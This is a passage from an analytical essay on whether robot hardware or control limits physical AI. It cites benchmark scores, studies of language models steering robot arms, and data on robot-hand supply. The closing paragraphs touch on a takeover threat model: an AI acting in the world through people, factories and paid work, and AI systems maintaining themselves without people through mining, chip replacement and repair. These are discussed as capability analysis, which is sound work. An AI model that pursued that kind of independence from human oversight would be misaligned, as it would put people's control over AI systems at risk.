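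Letting people and programs operate the same robot is the clearest way to separate the hardware from the control. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with pairs of robot arms that end in simple grippers. It tested 30 control programs on 42 simulated tasks and 10 of the programs on 18 real ones, such as hanging up mugs, plugging in a charger and putting the cap on a pen. Experienced people operated the same arms remotely. The table also includes Anthropic's later results for general-purpose models on the simulated tasks.

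| Who or what controls the arms | Simulated tasks | Real tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Expert people | 76.0% | 100% |
| Best specialised program, July 2026 | 8.8% | 12.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.8% | — |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 39.4% | — |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 64.9% | — |

People completed every real task in every trial, so the arms and grippers were good enough for the tasks, and the programs failed for other reasons. When Chen and colleagues changed the lighting, background, clutter and objects in one group of simulated tasks, the score of the best program overall fell from 22 out of 100 to less than 2, although the arms were the same. Later results also suggest that the arms were not what limited the programs, since scores on the same simulated arms rose severalfold in four months. Comparing the rows requires some caution, because Berman and colleagues found that a model's performance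 depends as much on the robot and how the model is connected to it as on the model itself.

In experiments by Berman and colleagues, language models that chose each movement of a simulated arm completed at most 5.5 percent of a set of kitchen tasks. The researchers then gave the models a cursor they could place on the camera image to learn which object was there and how far away it was. On a subset of ten tasks, the strongest model's success rate rose from 6 to 32 percent, so part of its difficulty had evidently been working out where things were.

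Handling objects also takes speed. Billard (2024) gives the example of steadying a slipping package, which requires a response within milliseconds. The language models that Berman and colleagues tested could issue only about one command every 2.5 to 5 seconds, so the researchers paused the simulation while the models decided. Much of what the human nervous system does to handle objects is fast and automatic, and engineers have to build something equivalent.

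Control is therefore the main obstacle in the tasks tested this way, but those tasks used grippers and didn't test much of what fingers can do. For finer work, the three problems are hard to separate. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that what a control program can learn depends on which contacts the hand can make, sense and adjust. Pei finds little evidence that skills involving a lot of contact transfer from one kind of hand to another without further training.

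This supports classing the hand as non-cognitive but its control as cognitive. Engineers can already build rough equivalents of the bones and joints cheaply, but controlling them has proved harder. The difficulty may partly reflect a lack of data, since people have written down a great deal of their reasoning but hardly anyone has recorded how their fingers moved. Pei cites a comparison in which 10,000 hours of recordings from sensor gloves were more useful for training robots than 2 million hours of video from the web. If missing data is the main problem, engineers can collect it, and robots' clumsiness is only weak evidence that controlling hands requires a rare design.

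### Thinking and acting

Billard argues that better AI will not be enough for robots, because "a brain cannot manipulate items effectively without a body". This is true, but it concerns what a mind needs in order to act. Unlike a clever dolphin, an AI system has people and their industry to act for it. It can send a design to a factory, ask a person to run an experiment, or do paid work that involves only files.

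A model also doesn't have to control a robot's joints itself. Berman and colleagues found that language models handled objects far better when they could direct a separate program trained to move the robot's arm. The researchers conclude that a model needs only access to a competent controller to act capably in the physical world, and that tests of the model alone will underestimate what it can do.

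The physical preconditions would matter again if AI systems had to maintain themselves without people, because the systems would need machines that could mine ore, replace chips and repair one another. Today's robot hands are not reliable enough for that, but supply is growing. Pei cites Chinese market figures of about 19,000 robot hands shipped in 2025, with a forecast of 70,000 for 2026.
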